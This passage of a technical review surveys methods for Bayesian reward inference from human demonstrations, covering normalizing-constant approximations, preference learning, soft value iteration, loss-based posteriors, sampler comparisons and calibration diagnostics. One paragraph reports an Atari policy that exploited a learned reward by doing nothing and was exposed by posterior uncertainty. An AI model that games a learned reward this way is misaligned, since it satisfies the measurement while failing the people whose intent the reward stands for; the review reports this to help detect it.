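On German highway recordings of drivers the system had not seen, the typical error in predicting the gap between cars over the next ten seconds was 2.6 meters with independent noise and 2.5 with noise that persists over time. The corresponding Bayesian baselines had errors of 4.0 and 3.4 meters. They used one set of parameters for all drivers, because running MCMC for every driver would have taken too long. The experiment therefore shows the value of fitting each driver separately, which the network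 makes fast enough to be practical. How close the network's posteriors are to exact ones remains untested, and real drivers have no known true parameters to check against.

The later rounds may also change the effective prior. Kong and colleagues draw many of the new θ values from the network's own posteriors for observed drivers, to concentrate simulation where it is useful. Unless training corrects for this, the network learns a posterior in which the distribution of the draws replaces the prior. Their stated objective has no such correction. In the one-number example, if all the training values came from the exact posterior, the network would in effect count the three demonstrations twice and give a standard deviation of 2.4 instead of 3.4. Kong and colleagues keep some draws from the original prior, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

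When a person's state changes during an interaction, a learner can also run the simulator as the interaction unfolds. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) tracks the cognitive state of a driver who is taking over from an automated system. The method keeps a set of weighted candidate parameters, simulates the driver under each one, and gives more weight to candidates whose simulated path resembles the driver's recent path. It doesn't require training an inference network, but every update requires a new simulation for every candidate.

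#### Replacing the person instead of the posterior

A neural network can also replace the simulated person. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2024) studies people who reach for a target or reproduce a quantity, such as a distance, that they perceive imperfectly. The modeled person chooses the action with the lowest expected cost given uncertain perception and imprecise movement. Finding that action usually takes a slow numerical search, which inference would have to repeat for every candidate cost function.

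Straub and colleagues trained a small network to output the best action directly for any parameters in a wide range. Training took about ten minutes, with 500,000 steps on batches of 256. Once the network replaced the search, ordinary gradient-based MCMC drew 20,000 posterior samples for a typical set of 60 trials in ten seconds. On simulated data with a known solution, the posteriors closely matched those from the exact formula. Straub and colleagues point out that this is not strictly likelihood-free inference, because the researcher still has an explicit likelihood and the network only supplies the action inside it. This leaves fewer places for error, since the network can only get the action wrong, and researchers can check that action against a numerical solution.

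*MAVRL* (2026) uses a network to approximate the posterior over rewards when people give several kinds of feedback, a problem it calls "generally doubly intractable". It uses variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior. Standard variational inference still evaluates the likelihood of the feedback during training, so it avoids computing the posterior's overall constant, but any hard normalizer in the likelihood remains.

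#### Learning from people with known rewards

No simulator is needed if one can collect behavior from people whose rewards are known. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network on pairs of behavior and reward to predict the reward of any state from a few examples of behavior. Their only assumption about how people turn rewards into behavior is that it stays the same between training and use.

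The tests used scripted demonstrators instead of people. The network learned from 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labeled with their rewards. In one task, a simulated arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the demonstrators only reached toward the goal without touching the object. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. The imitation methods made no progress. A Boltzmann model of someone trying to move the object would have fit these gestures poorly.

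The method needs a lot of labeled data for hard tasks. With 80 tasks and 100 labeled states in each, performance on a version of the pick-and-place task was close to zero. The method also returns only one reward function. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this function converges to the posterior mean, which is all a robot needs to maximize expected reward in the same environment. A network that outputs a full distribution could also learn the posterior's width from the same kind of data.

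## The case for likelihoods that need no hard normalizer

A robot's designer often chooses what to ask a person and always chooses the model used to interpret the answer. Either choice can make the normalizer easy to compute, and ordinary Metropolis-Hastings then works without auxiliary draws, noisy estimates or tolerances.

### Comparing pairs of trajectories

Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, learn from statements that one trajectory is better than another. With two options, the Boltzmann rule becomes the Bradley-Terry model:

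P(A preferred to B | θ) = exp(β R(A, θ)) / [exp(β R(A, θ)) + exp(β R(B, θ))]

The likelihood is a product of such factors, one for each answer. The trajectories already exist, so the robot has nothing to plan or simulate. With a linear reward, it adds up each trajectory's features once and stores the totals.

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) applied this to Atari games in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. They trained a neural network to compress each screen into 64 features, froze it, and sampled only the weights on those features. For 12 recorded games, scoring a proposal takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications and a sum over 66 pairs. A laptop drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes. Standard Bayesian reward learning would have needed more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor for a single sample.

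However, a comparison gives the robot less information than a demonstration. Fisher information, the expected curvature of the log-likelihood at the true parameter, measures the difference. In the one-number example at θ = 5, a demonstration has an information of 0.033. A comparison between two heights a distance d apart has an information of d²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the higher one. This is at most 0.018, when d = 0.48, and averages 0.010 over random pairs. One demonstration therefore provides about as much information as two well-chosen comparisons or three random ones. With several features the gap is wider, because a comparison is informative only about the direction in which the two feature totals differ.

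Comparisons also provide little information about the length of θ when all the answers agree. Suppose the person chooses the higher of two heights 0.48 apart three times in a row. The likelihood, 1/(1 + e^(−0.48θ))³, keeps rising up to θ = 20, and the posterior mean is 11.4, close to the prior mean of 10. Only an occasional choice of the lower height, which happens about one time in twelve at θ = 5, can rule out large values. Brown and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the length of the weight vector at one.

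In 100 small grid worlds, they compared a learner given optimal demonstrations with one given an equal number of random trajectories, ranked by true reward. The learner with rankings did much worse when it had few comparisons. With two trajectories, and so one comparison, its average loss from acting on the inferred reward was 1.779, compared with 0.044 for the learner with demonstrations. With five trajectories the losses were 0.421 and 0.033, and with ten the learners did equally well. However, ten ranked trajectories contain 45 pairs, which the likelihood treats as 45 independent answers. Someone who ranks A above B and B above C almost has to rank A above C, so the posterior is probably too narrow.

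In the Atari games, the posterior helped to expose a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that exploited the learned reward. In Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing had the highest predicted average return, 102.5, against 57.6 for the best of four policies that played. The do-nothing policy's 5th percentile under the posterior was −1,557, which was a clear warning. The posterior was less helpful in Breakout, where doing nothing had a 5th percentile of 1.0, better than the 0.5 of a weak policy that scored points and the −370 of a policy that scored 401. Ranking one game from the do-nothing policy and one from the policy that scored 401 fixed both estimates. Brown and colleagues caution that their bounds depend on good features, a sampler that has converged, and accurate preferences.

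Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that sometimes there are no preferences to learn from. They want to learn from records of doctors' decisions, which contain actions but no rankings.

### Modeling one action at a time

Records of actions suit the model of Ramachandran and Amir, in which the person makes a separate Boltzmann choice in every state s:

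P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a, θ)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b, θ))

As before, the Q-values include all later reward. With five possible actions, the normalizer has five terms.

Ramachandran and Amir fold these sums into one constant, which they say their sampler can ignore because it needs only ratios of densities. The formula as printed is wrong, because the sums depend on the reward and do not cancel. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, for example, adding 0.1 to the reward of every state raises every Q-value by 1 and changes none of the person's choices. But at β = 1, the printed formula would make ten observed actions e^10, or about 22,000, times more likely. Their proof of fast convergence also leaves out the sums. Later papers include them, which takes almost no computation once the Q-values are known.

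Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, reduces the planning needed for each proposed reward by storing the optimal policy for the current one. While that policy is still optimal for the proposed reward, the Q-values are linear in the rewards. Otherwise, the sampler restarts planning from the old policy, which usually needs only a few changes.

With the Q-values and the sampled rewards, the robot can also estimate how much its current policy might lose in each state. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) have the robot ask for help in the state where a high percentile of this loss is largest, and stop asking once that percentile is low enough in every state. This stopping rule relies on the tail of the posterior, which a single best estimate does not provide.

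#### Sampling the values first

ValueWalk, the method of Bajgar and colleagues, proposes Q-values and works out the rewards that would produce them:

R = (I − γP) Q

Here R and Q list the rewards and values of all state-action pairs, I is the identity matrix, and P contains the probabilities of going from one pair to the next. If an action has a Q-value of 10 and leads to a state worth 8, then at γ = 0.9 its reward must be 10 − 0.9 × 8 = 2.8. The prior is a density over rewards but the chain moves through Q-values, so the sampler multiplies the prior by det(I − γP) to account for the change of variables.

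On a nine-state grid, ValueWalk and PolicyWalk gave matching posteriors. Bajgar and colleagues also ran PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the sampler ValueWalk uses, and measured how many seconds each method needed per effective sample.

| States | ValueWalk | PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Original PolicyWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 36 | 0.71 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
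| 144 | 0.77 | 18.4 | 246 |

At 144 states, ValueWalk is 320 times faster than the original. The better sampler accounts for a factor of 13, and starting from the values accounts for a further factor of 24.

ValueWalk is slower and less exact in continuous state spaces. Simulated tasks such as balancing a pole took between 2 and 19 hours. Chan and van der Schaar's variational method took one to five minutes, but its posteriors on the small grid were much too narrow. The continuous version also drops the determinant, which in effect changes the prior, although Bajgar and colleagues found this made no significant difference in practice. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* limits planning in another way. It estimates the likelihood with kernel densities, so the number of planning runs no longer depends on the number of MCMC steps.

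With continuous actions, the sum over actions becomes an integral. Bajgar and colleagues approximate it with sampled actions, but note that simple schemes break down when actions have many dimensions. The normalizer is therefore hard to compute again for an arm that moves seven joints at once, although the integral is over a smaller space.

#### A different model of the person

The action-level and trajectory-level models make different predictions for the same options. Suppose a room has a left door that opens onto one path and a right door that opens onto ten, and all eleven paths have the same reward. Under the trajectory model, each path has probability 1/11, so a person goes left 9% of the time. Under the action model, both doors have the same Q-value, so the person goes left half the time. Lecture slides from UT Austin (2021) call the action model's behavior label bias and count it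 against the model, because it favors paths with few branches whether or not they are good.

Whether it is a fault depends on the person. Someone who decides at the door, knowing that everything beyond is equally good, may well go left half the time. But a robot that applies one model to a person who follows the other will misinterpret the choice of door, even if it computes the likelihood exactly.

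### Soft value iteration

In small discrete problems, the designer can keep the trajectory model and still compute Z(θ) exactly. Suppose that the reward is a sum of terms r(s), one for each state visited, and that each action a leads from s to a known next state s_a. Working backward from the final time T, compute

V_T(s) = β r(s)

V_t(s) = β r(s) + log Σ_a exp(V_{t+1}(s_a))

The exponential of V_t(s) is the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all trajectories that start in s at time t. At the starting state and time 0, this sum is Z(θ). The recursion resembles value iteration, a standard planning method, but it is called "soft" because it replaces the maximum over actions with a smooth version.

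The recursion saves work by adding up shared endings only once. A grid with ten positions at each of 20 steps has 10^20 trajectories, but the recursion adds up only about 1,900 terms. The same values can be used to draw trajectories exactly, because the modeled person takes action a with probability proportional to exp(V_{t+1}(s_a)). In the door example, the right door leads to a state with ten times as many continuations, so the person takes it ten times as often.

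In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020) found that the published algorithms for Ziebart and colleagues' model only approximated the quantities needed for learning, and the original authors confirmed this. They derived an exact algorithm, based on a recursion, that allows demonstrations of different lengths and takes time proportional to the length of the longest one. It recovered rewards better than the approximate algorithms. Snoswell and colleagues estimate a single best reward, but a Bayesian learner would run the recursion once for every proposed θ and use the resulting Z in the ordinary acceptance ratio.

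When actions have random outcomes, the designer must choose between two versions of the model. Snoswell and colleagues weight each trajectory by the probability of its outcomes, which puts the average over next states outside the exponential. The maximum causal entropy model averages V itself over next states, inside the exponential. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called the causal model the field's most popular formulation.

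The choice of model matters for gambles. Suppose that β = 1 and a person can choose between a sure reward of 2 and a gamble that gives 0 or 4 with equal probability. The causal model gives each option a probability of 50%. The other model gives the gamble a weight of (1 + e⁴)/2, or about 27.8, and the sure reward a weight of e², or about 7.4, so the person gambles 79% of the time. A robot using that model would predict that people act as if they could influence their luck.

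The recursion scales badly with the number of joints. If each of seven joints has ten positions and can move up, move down or stay at each step, there are 10 million states and 2,187 actions. Over 20 steps, the recursion then has to compute about 440 billion terms for one value of θ, and a sampler has to do this for thousands of values. Including the speed of each joint would multiply the number of states again.

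A coarser grid reduces the work but changes the answer. If the one-number example uses only ten heights, at the midpoints of ten equal cells, the estimate of Z is 1% too low at θ = 5 and 6% too low at θ = 12. With three demonstrations, the 6% error compounds to 19%. The computation would be exact if the person could choose only those ten heights.

### Replacing the likelihood with a loss

Generalized Bayesian inference gives up the likelihood altogether. It measures how badly θ fits each demonstration with a loss ℓ, and forms

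posterior(θ) ∝ P(θ) exp(−w Σ ℓ(ξᵢ, θ))

If ℓ is the negative log-likelihood and w = 1, this is Bayes' rule. Other losses can avoid Z(θ) because Z does not depend on the behavior. It cancels in the ratio of two behaviors' probabilities at the same θ, and it drops out of the gradient of the log-probability with respect to behavior.

In the one-number example, the slope of log P(x | θ) with respect to x is simply θ. One can compare this with the slope of the distribution that produced the demonstrations, giving each height a weight of x(1 − x) so that the ends of the range cause no trouble. Integration by parts removes the unknown slope and leaves the loss

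ℓ(x, θ) = ½ x(1 − x) θ² + (1 − 2x) θ

For the heights 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the losses add up to 0.23θ² − 1.8θ, which is lowest at θ = 3.9. The likelihood peaks at 4.8, so the estimate is reasonable for only three data points. Computing it required no integral over behaviors, no simulation and no Markov chain.

The width of this posterior depends on w, which the loss does not determine. Before the limits of the prior cut it off, the posterior is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.47/√w. With w = 1, it is less than half as wide as the exact posterior, whose standard deviation is 3.4. Setting w to about 0.19 would match the two widths, but the designer would need the exact posterior to know that. Multiplying the weights x(1 − x) by four would be an equally good choice and would halve the standard deviation without moving the peak.

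#### A closed-form posterior for discrete data

Laplante, Altamirano and colleagues (2026), in *Conjugate Generalized Bayesian Inference for Discrete Doubly Intractable Problems*, developed a similar loss for discrete data. They compare each observation x with a few neighbors x′, such as the same grid with one point changed. For a Boltzmann model with a linear reward,

log [P(x′ | θ) / P(x | θ)] = β θ · [Φ(x′) − Φ(x)]

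Their loss is the squared difference between this log-ratio and the log-ratio estimated from the data, averaged over neighbors and observations. The loss is quadratic in θ, so a Gaussian prior gives a Gaussian posterior, whose mean and covariance come from solving a small linear system.

Laplante and colleagues report that their method is between 10 and 6,000 times faster than existing ones. The largest figure comes from a model of 2,000 counts, where their method took 0.02 seconds and an earlier generalized Bayesian method took about 130 seconds, most of it spent choosing w. On the same model, ordinary MCMC with a truncated normalizer took 0.45 seconds for 1,000 draws and 2.25 seconds for 5,000, so their method was about 20 to 100 times faster than standard Bayesian inference. On a 171 × 171 map of Antarctic ice thickness, their method took half a second and an auxiliary-variable sampler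 of the exchange type took more than 35 minutes. The two posteriors did not agree, which Laplante and colleagues attribute to a model that fits the map poorly.

Under their conditions, the posterior concentrates on the θ with the smallest expected loss as data accumulate. If the model is right, this is the true θ. But the posterior is not the probability of θ given the data, and a ratio of 10 between two values of θ does not mean that the data support one ten times as strongly as the other.

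Laplante and colleagues therefore choose w separately, so that over repeated data sets, credible regions contain the true parameter about as often as their stated level. Their values of w range from 1.38 for one set of counts to 0.005 for the ice map. With w = 1, the posterior for the map would have been about 14 times narrower. A single w also stretches or shrinks the posterior equally in every direction, so it cannot correct a posterior that is too narrow for one reward parameter and too wide for another.

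The method also needs an estimate of how often each observed behavior and its neighbors occur, which three demonstrations cannot provide. Suppose heights come in steps of 0.1 and the method compares each demonstration with the heights just above and below it. Each of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 occurred once, and 0.6 and 1.0 never did. These frequencies are symmetric around 0.8, so the loss is lowest at θ = 0, as if the person did not care about height. The likelihood reflects the fact that the person never chose any height below 0.7, but this loss depends only on the demonstrated heights and their immediate neighbors. Laplante and colleagues' data sets had hundreds or thousands of observations, or consisted of a single large grid whose many similar neighborhoods served as repeated observations.

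## Bias, variance and cost compared

A designer who keeps the trajectory-level Boltzmann model on a robot arm still has to deal with its normalizer. Running times from simple examples, such as the extra 20% that Hoegerman and Losey measured for double MH, give little guidance for an arm. Accuracy per simulated trajectory is a more useful measure.

An emulator estimates Z at a limited number of reward parameters before sampling starts, fits a smooth surface through the estimates, and takes Z from that surface during sampling. An adaptive chain starts with a rough average over simulated trajectories and adds more trajectories to the average as it runs.

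In the table, K is the number of demonstrations, c is the relative variance of a single-draw estimate of Z, and m is the number of inner steps. The bias column assumes people follow the Boltzmann model.

| Method | What it requires | Bias in the limit | What drives its variance | Cost per proposal and how it grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving Z out | Reward formula | Large unless Z is constant | Only the Markov chain | No simulation |
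| Averaging over a stored library | Known set of trajectories | Shrinks as the library grows | Rare trajectories with high reward | No new simulation; library size grows with K and exponentially with trajectory dimension |
| Best trajectory | A planner | Can remain however large β is | Only the Markov chain | One planning problem |
| Exchange | Exact draws | None | Chance variation in simulated feature totals | K exact draws |
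| Double MH | A Markov chain over trajectories | Depends on m | Same as exchange | K × m trajectories; m grows with dimension and obstacles |
| Pseudo-marginal | Unbiased estimate of 1/Z^K, plus a bound on Z estimates or signed weights | None | Error in the log-likelihood estimate | About K²c draws; c grows exponentially with dimension |
| ABC | Simulator and summary | Set by the tolerance | Rejected simulations | K simulations; acceptance falls exponentially with the number of features |
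| Neural posterior estimation | Simulator | Whatever error the network keeps | Size of the training set | No simulation after training |
| Emulator | Estimates of Z at chosen θ | Interpolation error | Errors in those estimates | No simulation after set-up; set-up grows quickly with the number of features |
| Adaptive chain | Independent draws, bounds on exponentiated reward | None | Same as averaging | About two new draws on one good schedule |
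| Pairwise comparisons | Answers about two trajectories | None | Little information per answer | No simulation |
| Soft value iteration | Small discrete problem | None | Only the Markov chain | One recursion; grows exponentially with the number of joints |
| Loss-based posterior | Reward slopes or neighboring behaviors | A different target | Few or unrepresentative demonstrations | No simulation |

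Several rows depend on c, which is about 1.5 in the one-number example at θ = 5 and about 10,900 for ten such numbers. The exchange algorithm avoids this growth, and its computation rises only in proportion to K. It would be the obvious choice for demonstrations if exact draws took no effort, but they are easy mostly in problems where Z is also easy to compute.

### Where exact draws are easy

In a small grid world with predictable motion, soft value iteration gives both Z and exact trajectories. Both are also available in linear-quadratic problems, where the physics is linear and the reward is a downward-curving quadratic, because the Boltzmann distribution over trajectories is then a Gaussian whose normalizer can be computed from a determinant. In the one-number example, the formula for an exact draw contains e^θ − 1, which equals θZ(θ). Ordinary Metropolis-Hastings can use Z directly in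 all three cases, whereas exchange would simulate K behaviors per proposal and accept fewer proposals.

Rejection sampling produces exact draws without computing Z, but its attempts also provide a good estimate of Z. Let f be the exponentiated reward of a uniform draw, with mean Z and upper bound U. The sampler needs about U/Z attempts per exact draw. Since f never exceeds U, the mean of f² is at most UZ, and the relative variance of a single attempt is at most U/Z − 1. Averaging f over the attempts needed for M exact draws therefore estimates Z with a relative variance below 1/M. The attempts needed for 100 exact draws at some θ would give Z(θ) to within about 10% or better. For ten numbers at θ = 5, the 10 million attempts needed for one exact draw would give Z to within about 3%.

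A sampler can also reuse a stored library of draws at every θ. In the one-number example, the 30,000 exact draws for an exchange run of 10,000 proposals take about 190,000 uniform attempts. A library of 10,000 uniform behaviors estimates Z to within about 1% at θ = 5 and 3% at θ = 20. It requires about a nineteenth of the simulation but leaves a small bias, which exchange does not. Exchange is better when only a few attempts are possible at each proposal. At θ = 5, three exact draws take about 15 uniform attempts. Estimating Z from a fresh average of 15 uniform draws would inflate the likelihood there by more than half, while exchange would still target the right posterior.

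A case from statistics shows the same overlap. Kang, Hughes and Haran (2021), in *Measuring Sample Quality in Algorithms for Intractable Normalizing Function Problems*, modeled the number of takeover bids that 126 American firms received. The model's normalizer is an infinite sum, but an exact rejection sampler exists, so they could use the exchange algorithm as a reference. For one coefficient, ordinary Metropolis-Hastings with the sum cut off after the term for nine bids matched the reference median of 0.31 and both 5% tails. Cutting the sum off after three bids gave a median of 0.45 and put 47% of the samples in the reference's upper 5% tail.

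Coupling from the past can produce exact draws from an Ising model with far too many configurations to sum over. Exact draws at several values of θ are enough to estimate ratios of Z, because the slope of log Z is β times the average feature total. In the one-number example, the true averages at θ = 3, 4 and 5 are 0.719, 0.769 and 0.807. From these, Simpson's rule, which integrates a curve from three points, gives log(Z(5)/Z(3)) = 1.5335, matching the exact value to four decimals. With 100 exact draws at each point in place of the true averages, the estimated ratio would typically be off by about 3%.

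Exchange is convenient when exact draws are available, but it is seldom the only option. Its advantage grows with the number of features, because covering a space of many reward parameters takes many points, while exchange needs draws only at the parameter values the chain proposes. However, exact draws are rarely available for large problems, as *Empirical-Bayes Elastic-Net Computation for Exponential Random Graph Models* (2026) points out for social networks.

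### Exactness without exact draws

Some methods that use approximate draws can still converge to the exact posterior. Pseudo-marginal sampling with annealed trajectories is one example, and Kang and colleagues describe two adaptive methods whose approximation error vanishes over a long run.

The adaptive exchange algorithm runs an auxiliary chain alongside the main one. The auxiliary chain simulates data at a fixed set of parameter values and stores the results, and the main chain takes its auxiliary draws from this growing store. The other method, by Atchadé, Lartillot and Robert, also spreads a set of points over the parameter space, and it estimates Z by importance sampling from all the data simulated so far. Both converge to the exact posterior under suitable conditions, but the set of points has to cover the plausible parameter values.

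Storing those simulations can take a lot of memory. With a linear reward, a designer needs to store only the feature totals, so memory should be less of a problem than for models without such summaries. But *Bayesian Inference in the Presence of Intractable Normalizing Functions* timed the methods on models of increasing size and found double MH faster than either adaptive method. Russian roulette required too much computation to include at the larger sizes.

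Chen and colleagues' timings seem to favor pseudo-marginal sampling in large models. With 70 variables, their unbiased sampler, using proposals that follow an estimated gradient, produced 6.0 effective samples per minute, compared with 1.7 for exchange with an inner chain. With 50 variables, exchange was faster, producing about 14.5 per minute compared with about 7.5 for the unbiased sampler.

But the gradient accounts for nearly all of the exchange algorithm's time in this comparison. With 50 variables, the algorithm took 0.04 minutes using simple random steps and 5.4 minutes using the gradient. With random steps it produced about 1,900 effective samples per minute, while the unbiased sampler produced fewer than 7. Chen and colleagues left out random steps for 70 and 100 variables because the chains moved too poorly. Their results for large models therefore compare whole algorithms, including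 the proposals, and give little information about which way of handling Z takes less computation.

Effective sample size is also a poor guide when the sampler may be targeting the wrong distribution. On a 30 × 30 Ising grid, Kang and colleagues ran double MH with different numbers of inner sweeps. A single sweep gave the largest effective sample size, but it put 9% of the samples in each tail, where the exact posterior has 5%. Four sweeps gave the correct tail probabilities. The single-sweep posterior was too wide, which is the error to expect when an inner chain starts at the data and stops too early.

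### The curvature diagnostic

Kang and colleagues developed the curvature diagnostic to detect such errors without knowing the exact posterior. Let u(θ) be the slope of the log posterior density and u′(θ) its curvature. For a single parameter, the diagnostic averages

d(θ) = u(θ)² + u′(θ)

over the samples. If π is the posterior density, then u² + u′ equals π″/π, so the average of d under the posterior is the integral of π″. This integral is zero when the density flattens out at both ends of its range. Samples from a different distribution will generally give some other average.

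For a linear reward, u is the slope of the log prior plus β[Φ(D) − K m(θ)], where m(θ) is the average feature total of a simulated demonstration. The curvature similarly depends on the variance of that total. One can estimate both by simulating behavior at each sampled θ, without ever computing Z. This gives the approximate curvature diagnostic. With n independent samples, it is

n d̄² / V

where d̄ is the average of d and V is the average of d². If the samples come from the posterior, this number follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for large n. It then exceeds 6.63 only 1% of the time, and Kang and colleagues use that value as the limit. For the correlated samples of a Markov chain, V has to account for the correlation. With p parameters, d has p(p + 1)/2 entries.

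The test is sensitive to errors in width. For a bell-shaped posterior and 10,000 independent samples, an error of about 2% brings the diagnostic near its limit. But it can miss two errors that offset each other. If the samples are 20% too narrow and their center is off by 0.6 posterior standard deviations, the average of d is still zero, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Checking that u also averages zero would catch this without further simulation. Kang and colleagues warn more generally that the diagnostic can miss errors in the distribution's shape. They offer a second test, based on a kernel Stein discrepancy, that compares averages of many functions and does not have this weakness.

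A prior with a hard edge can make the diagnostic reject a correct sampler. In the one-number example, the posterior density is still rising at θ = 0, where the prior cuts it off. The average of d is then about −0.018, and 1,000 independent draws from the exact posterior would give a diagnostic of about 30. Kang and colleagues avoided this in their network example by using a uniform prior 12 standard deviations wide, so the posterior had almost no probability near the edges.

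For a robot, the diagnostic could take more simulation than the inference. Kang and colleagues generated 200,000 auxiliary data sets for each distinct sampled θ. Even with parallel computing, this took about 5 hours for the Ising grid and 60 hours for a network of 30 people. Haran and colleagues report that reusing simulations from one θ at others, by reweighting them, makes this step much faster.

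The diagnostic's auxiliary simulations can also share the sampler's errors. If neither the inner chain nor the diagnostic's chain ever moves a trajectory to the other side of an obstacle, samples from the wrong posterior can pass the diagnostic.

### Comparing methods at equal quality

To compare methods fairly, Haran and colleagues tuned each one until its samples passed the diagnostic, then looked at the computing times of the methods that passed. A fixed bias makes the diagnostic grow with the number of samples, so passing means that the bias was too small to detect in a run of that length.

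They simulated their 30 × 30 Potts grid at θ = log 3, where the model switches from disorder to order on very large grids, which makes the example demanding. Each method ran for 300,000 steps. Double MH failed with 80 inner updates per step and passed with 100 or more. ABC passed at tolerances of 12, 13 and 14. An emulator passed with estimates at 20 values of θ, each from 500 samples, and took 2.4 minutes, the shortest time of any method that passed.

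The difference in the amount of simulation explains much of this result. Double MH with 100 inner updates made 30 million updates over the run, while the emulator's estimates used 10,000 samples, plus a short preliminary run of double MH to choose the 20 values. Park and Haran introduced the emulator in *A Function Emulation Approach for Doubly Intractable Distributions* (2018). They fit a Gaussian process to the estimates, and this works well if log Z is smooth and the chosen values cover the posterior.

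On the Florentine marriage network, where ABC failed, double MH with three inner updates per step was the fastest method that passed, taking 1.6 minutes for 200,000 steps. Atchadé and colleagues' adaptive method passed with at least 200 points and gave a similar posterior. A variational method that fitted a Gaussian to the posterior failed even after careful tuning. It scored 956 against a limit of 11.34 and did not capture the relationship between the two parameters.

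Haran and colleagues could not make this comparison for their largest model, which has 78 parameters and describes how 316 people answered 12 questions about verbal aggression. The diagnostic would have required a covariance matrix with 3,081 rows and columns, and estimating its entries reliably would have taken very long runs and a great deal of memory. They used double MH and set the inner length by a rule of thumb, ten times the number of respondents. They acknowledge that they have no better assurance about the result than this heuristic.

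None of these are reward problems. Their inner updates change a few connections or recolor part of a grid, while a new robot trajectory may require a physics simulation. The grid and the marriage network are also single observations with a single normalizer, so they resemble a connected sequence of corrections more than several independent demonstrations. The comparison also omitted pseudo-marginal sampling and exchange with exact draws.

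An emulator seems well suited to robot tasks with few features, such as the two to four in Hoegerman and Losey's experiments. For a fixed task and environment, Z(θ) does not depend on what the person demonstrates, so a designer could estimate it before the interaction and reuse the estimates for everyone who teaches the robot that task. A grid with five values for each of four features has 625 points. Simulating 500 trajectories at each point would take 312,500 simulations, about a tenth of what a corrected double MH run needs for three demonstrations and 100 inner steps. With ten features, the grid would have almost 10 million points. Haran and colleagues likewise expect emulators to be hard to use with many parameters.

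Longer trajectories also make it harder to estimate each point accurately. In the one-number example, 500 exact draws at θ = 4 estimate the ratio of Z at θ = 12 to Z at θ = 4 to within about 4%. If behavior consists of ten such numbers, the error rises to nearly 80%. A designer would then need intermediate values of θ or many more draws, and errors from the chains that produced the draws would carry over to the surface.

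### Refining the estimate less and less often

An emulator's designer must choose its accuracy before sampling. Hofstadler and Rudolf (2026), in *Error bounds for simultaneous Wasserstein contractive adaptive increasingly rare MCMC*, analyze chains that improve their estimate of Z as they run. Such a chain averages the exponentiated rewards of independent draws from a fixed distribution, adding new draws at steps 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, with each gap one step longer than the last. A run of 10,000 steps has about 140 updates. Between updates the estimate stays fixed, so the algorithm behaves like an ordinary Markov chain.

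After the j-th update, the average contains j^(1+α) draws, where the designer chooses α. A larger α reduces the error in Z sooner but makes each step slower, because the chain scores all stored draws at every proposed θ. Hofstadler and Rudolf bound the mean squared error of a posterior average after n steps, then calculate how much computation is enough to reduce this error to ε, assuming that simulating a draw and scoring one take about the same time.

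| α | Mean squared error after n steps | Computation for error ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/√n | 1/ε³ |
| 1 | log(n)/n | (log(1/ε)/ε)² |
| 3 | 1/n | 1/ε³ |

These rates omit constants. The best rates are close to 1/ε², when α is near 1. If Z were known, ordinary MCMC would need computation proportional to 1/ε, so not knowing Z roughly squares the computation in this analysis. Halving the typical error means dividing ε by four, which requires about sixteen times the computation instead of four times.

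The 1/ε² count looks better for a robot with a linear reward, because simulating a trajectory takes far longer than scoring one from its stored feature totals. With α = 1, the chain simulates only about two new trajectories per step, and the number of simulations grows like 1/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. Most of the 1/ε² comes from rescoring old trajectories, which only takes multiplying and adding a few stored numbers.

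A fixed library achieves about the same rates. Hofstadler and Rudolf's bound on the error from N independent draws falls like 1/N, so a chain of about 1/ε steps with a fixed library of about 1/ε draws also needs computation proportional to 1/ε². The adaptive schedule lets the designer run the chain without choosing ε in advance. A longer run keeps getting closer to the exact posterior, while a chain with a fixed library eventually stops improving.

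The guarantees require that chains run with any possible estimate of Z converge at a common rate. They also require upper and lower bounds on the exponentiated reward at each θ. The constant in the error bound includes the squared ratio of these bounds, averaged over the posterior. In the one-number example, the bounds are e^θ and 1, and the average squared ratio is about 10^14. The theorem therefore shows how fast the error falls, but not how many draws are enough in practice.

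The schedule does not reduce c either. For ten numbers at θ = 5, a run of 10,000 steps with α = 1 would collect nearly 20,000 uniform draws, but its final estimate of Z would still have a typical error of about 75%.

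## Whether the reward posteriors are calibrated

An approximation can get the posterior's mean right but its width wrong. This error does not affect a robot that acts only on the mean, but several safety rules depend on the width, such as Brown and colleagues' rule for when a robot can stop asking for help, and rules for handing control to a person when the chance of harm passes a limit.

Suppose a robot's posterior for its loss is bell-shaped and correctly centered, but half as wide as it should be. The loss will then exceed the reported 95th percentile 21% of the time instead of 5%. When the real chance of crossing a safety limit is 5%, the robot will estimate it as 1 in 2,000.

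### Simulation-based calibration

The standard test for such errors compares the posterior with known true values. For reward learning it runs as follows:

1. Draw a true θ from the prior.
2. Simulate K demonstrations from the Boltzmann model at that θ.
3. Run the inference on them and keep a fixed number of posterior draws, say 99.
4. Count how many of the draws are smaller than the true θ. This count is the rank of the truth, from 0 to 99.
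5. Repeat for many simulated people and plot a histogram of the ranks.

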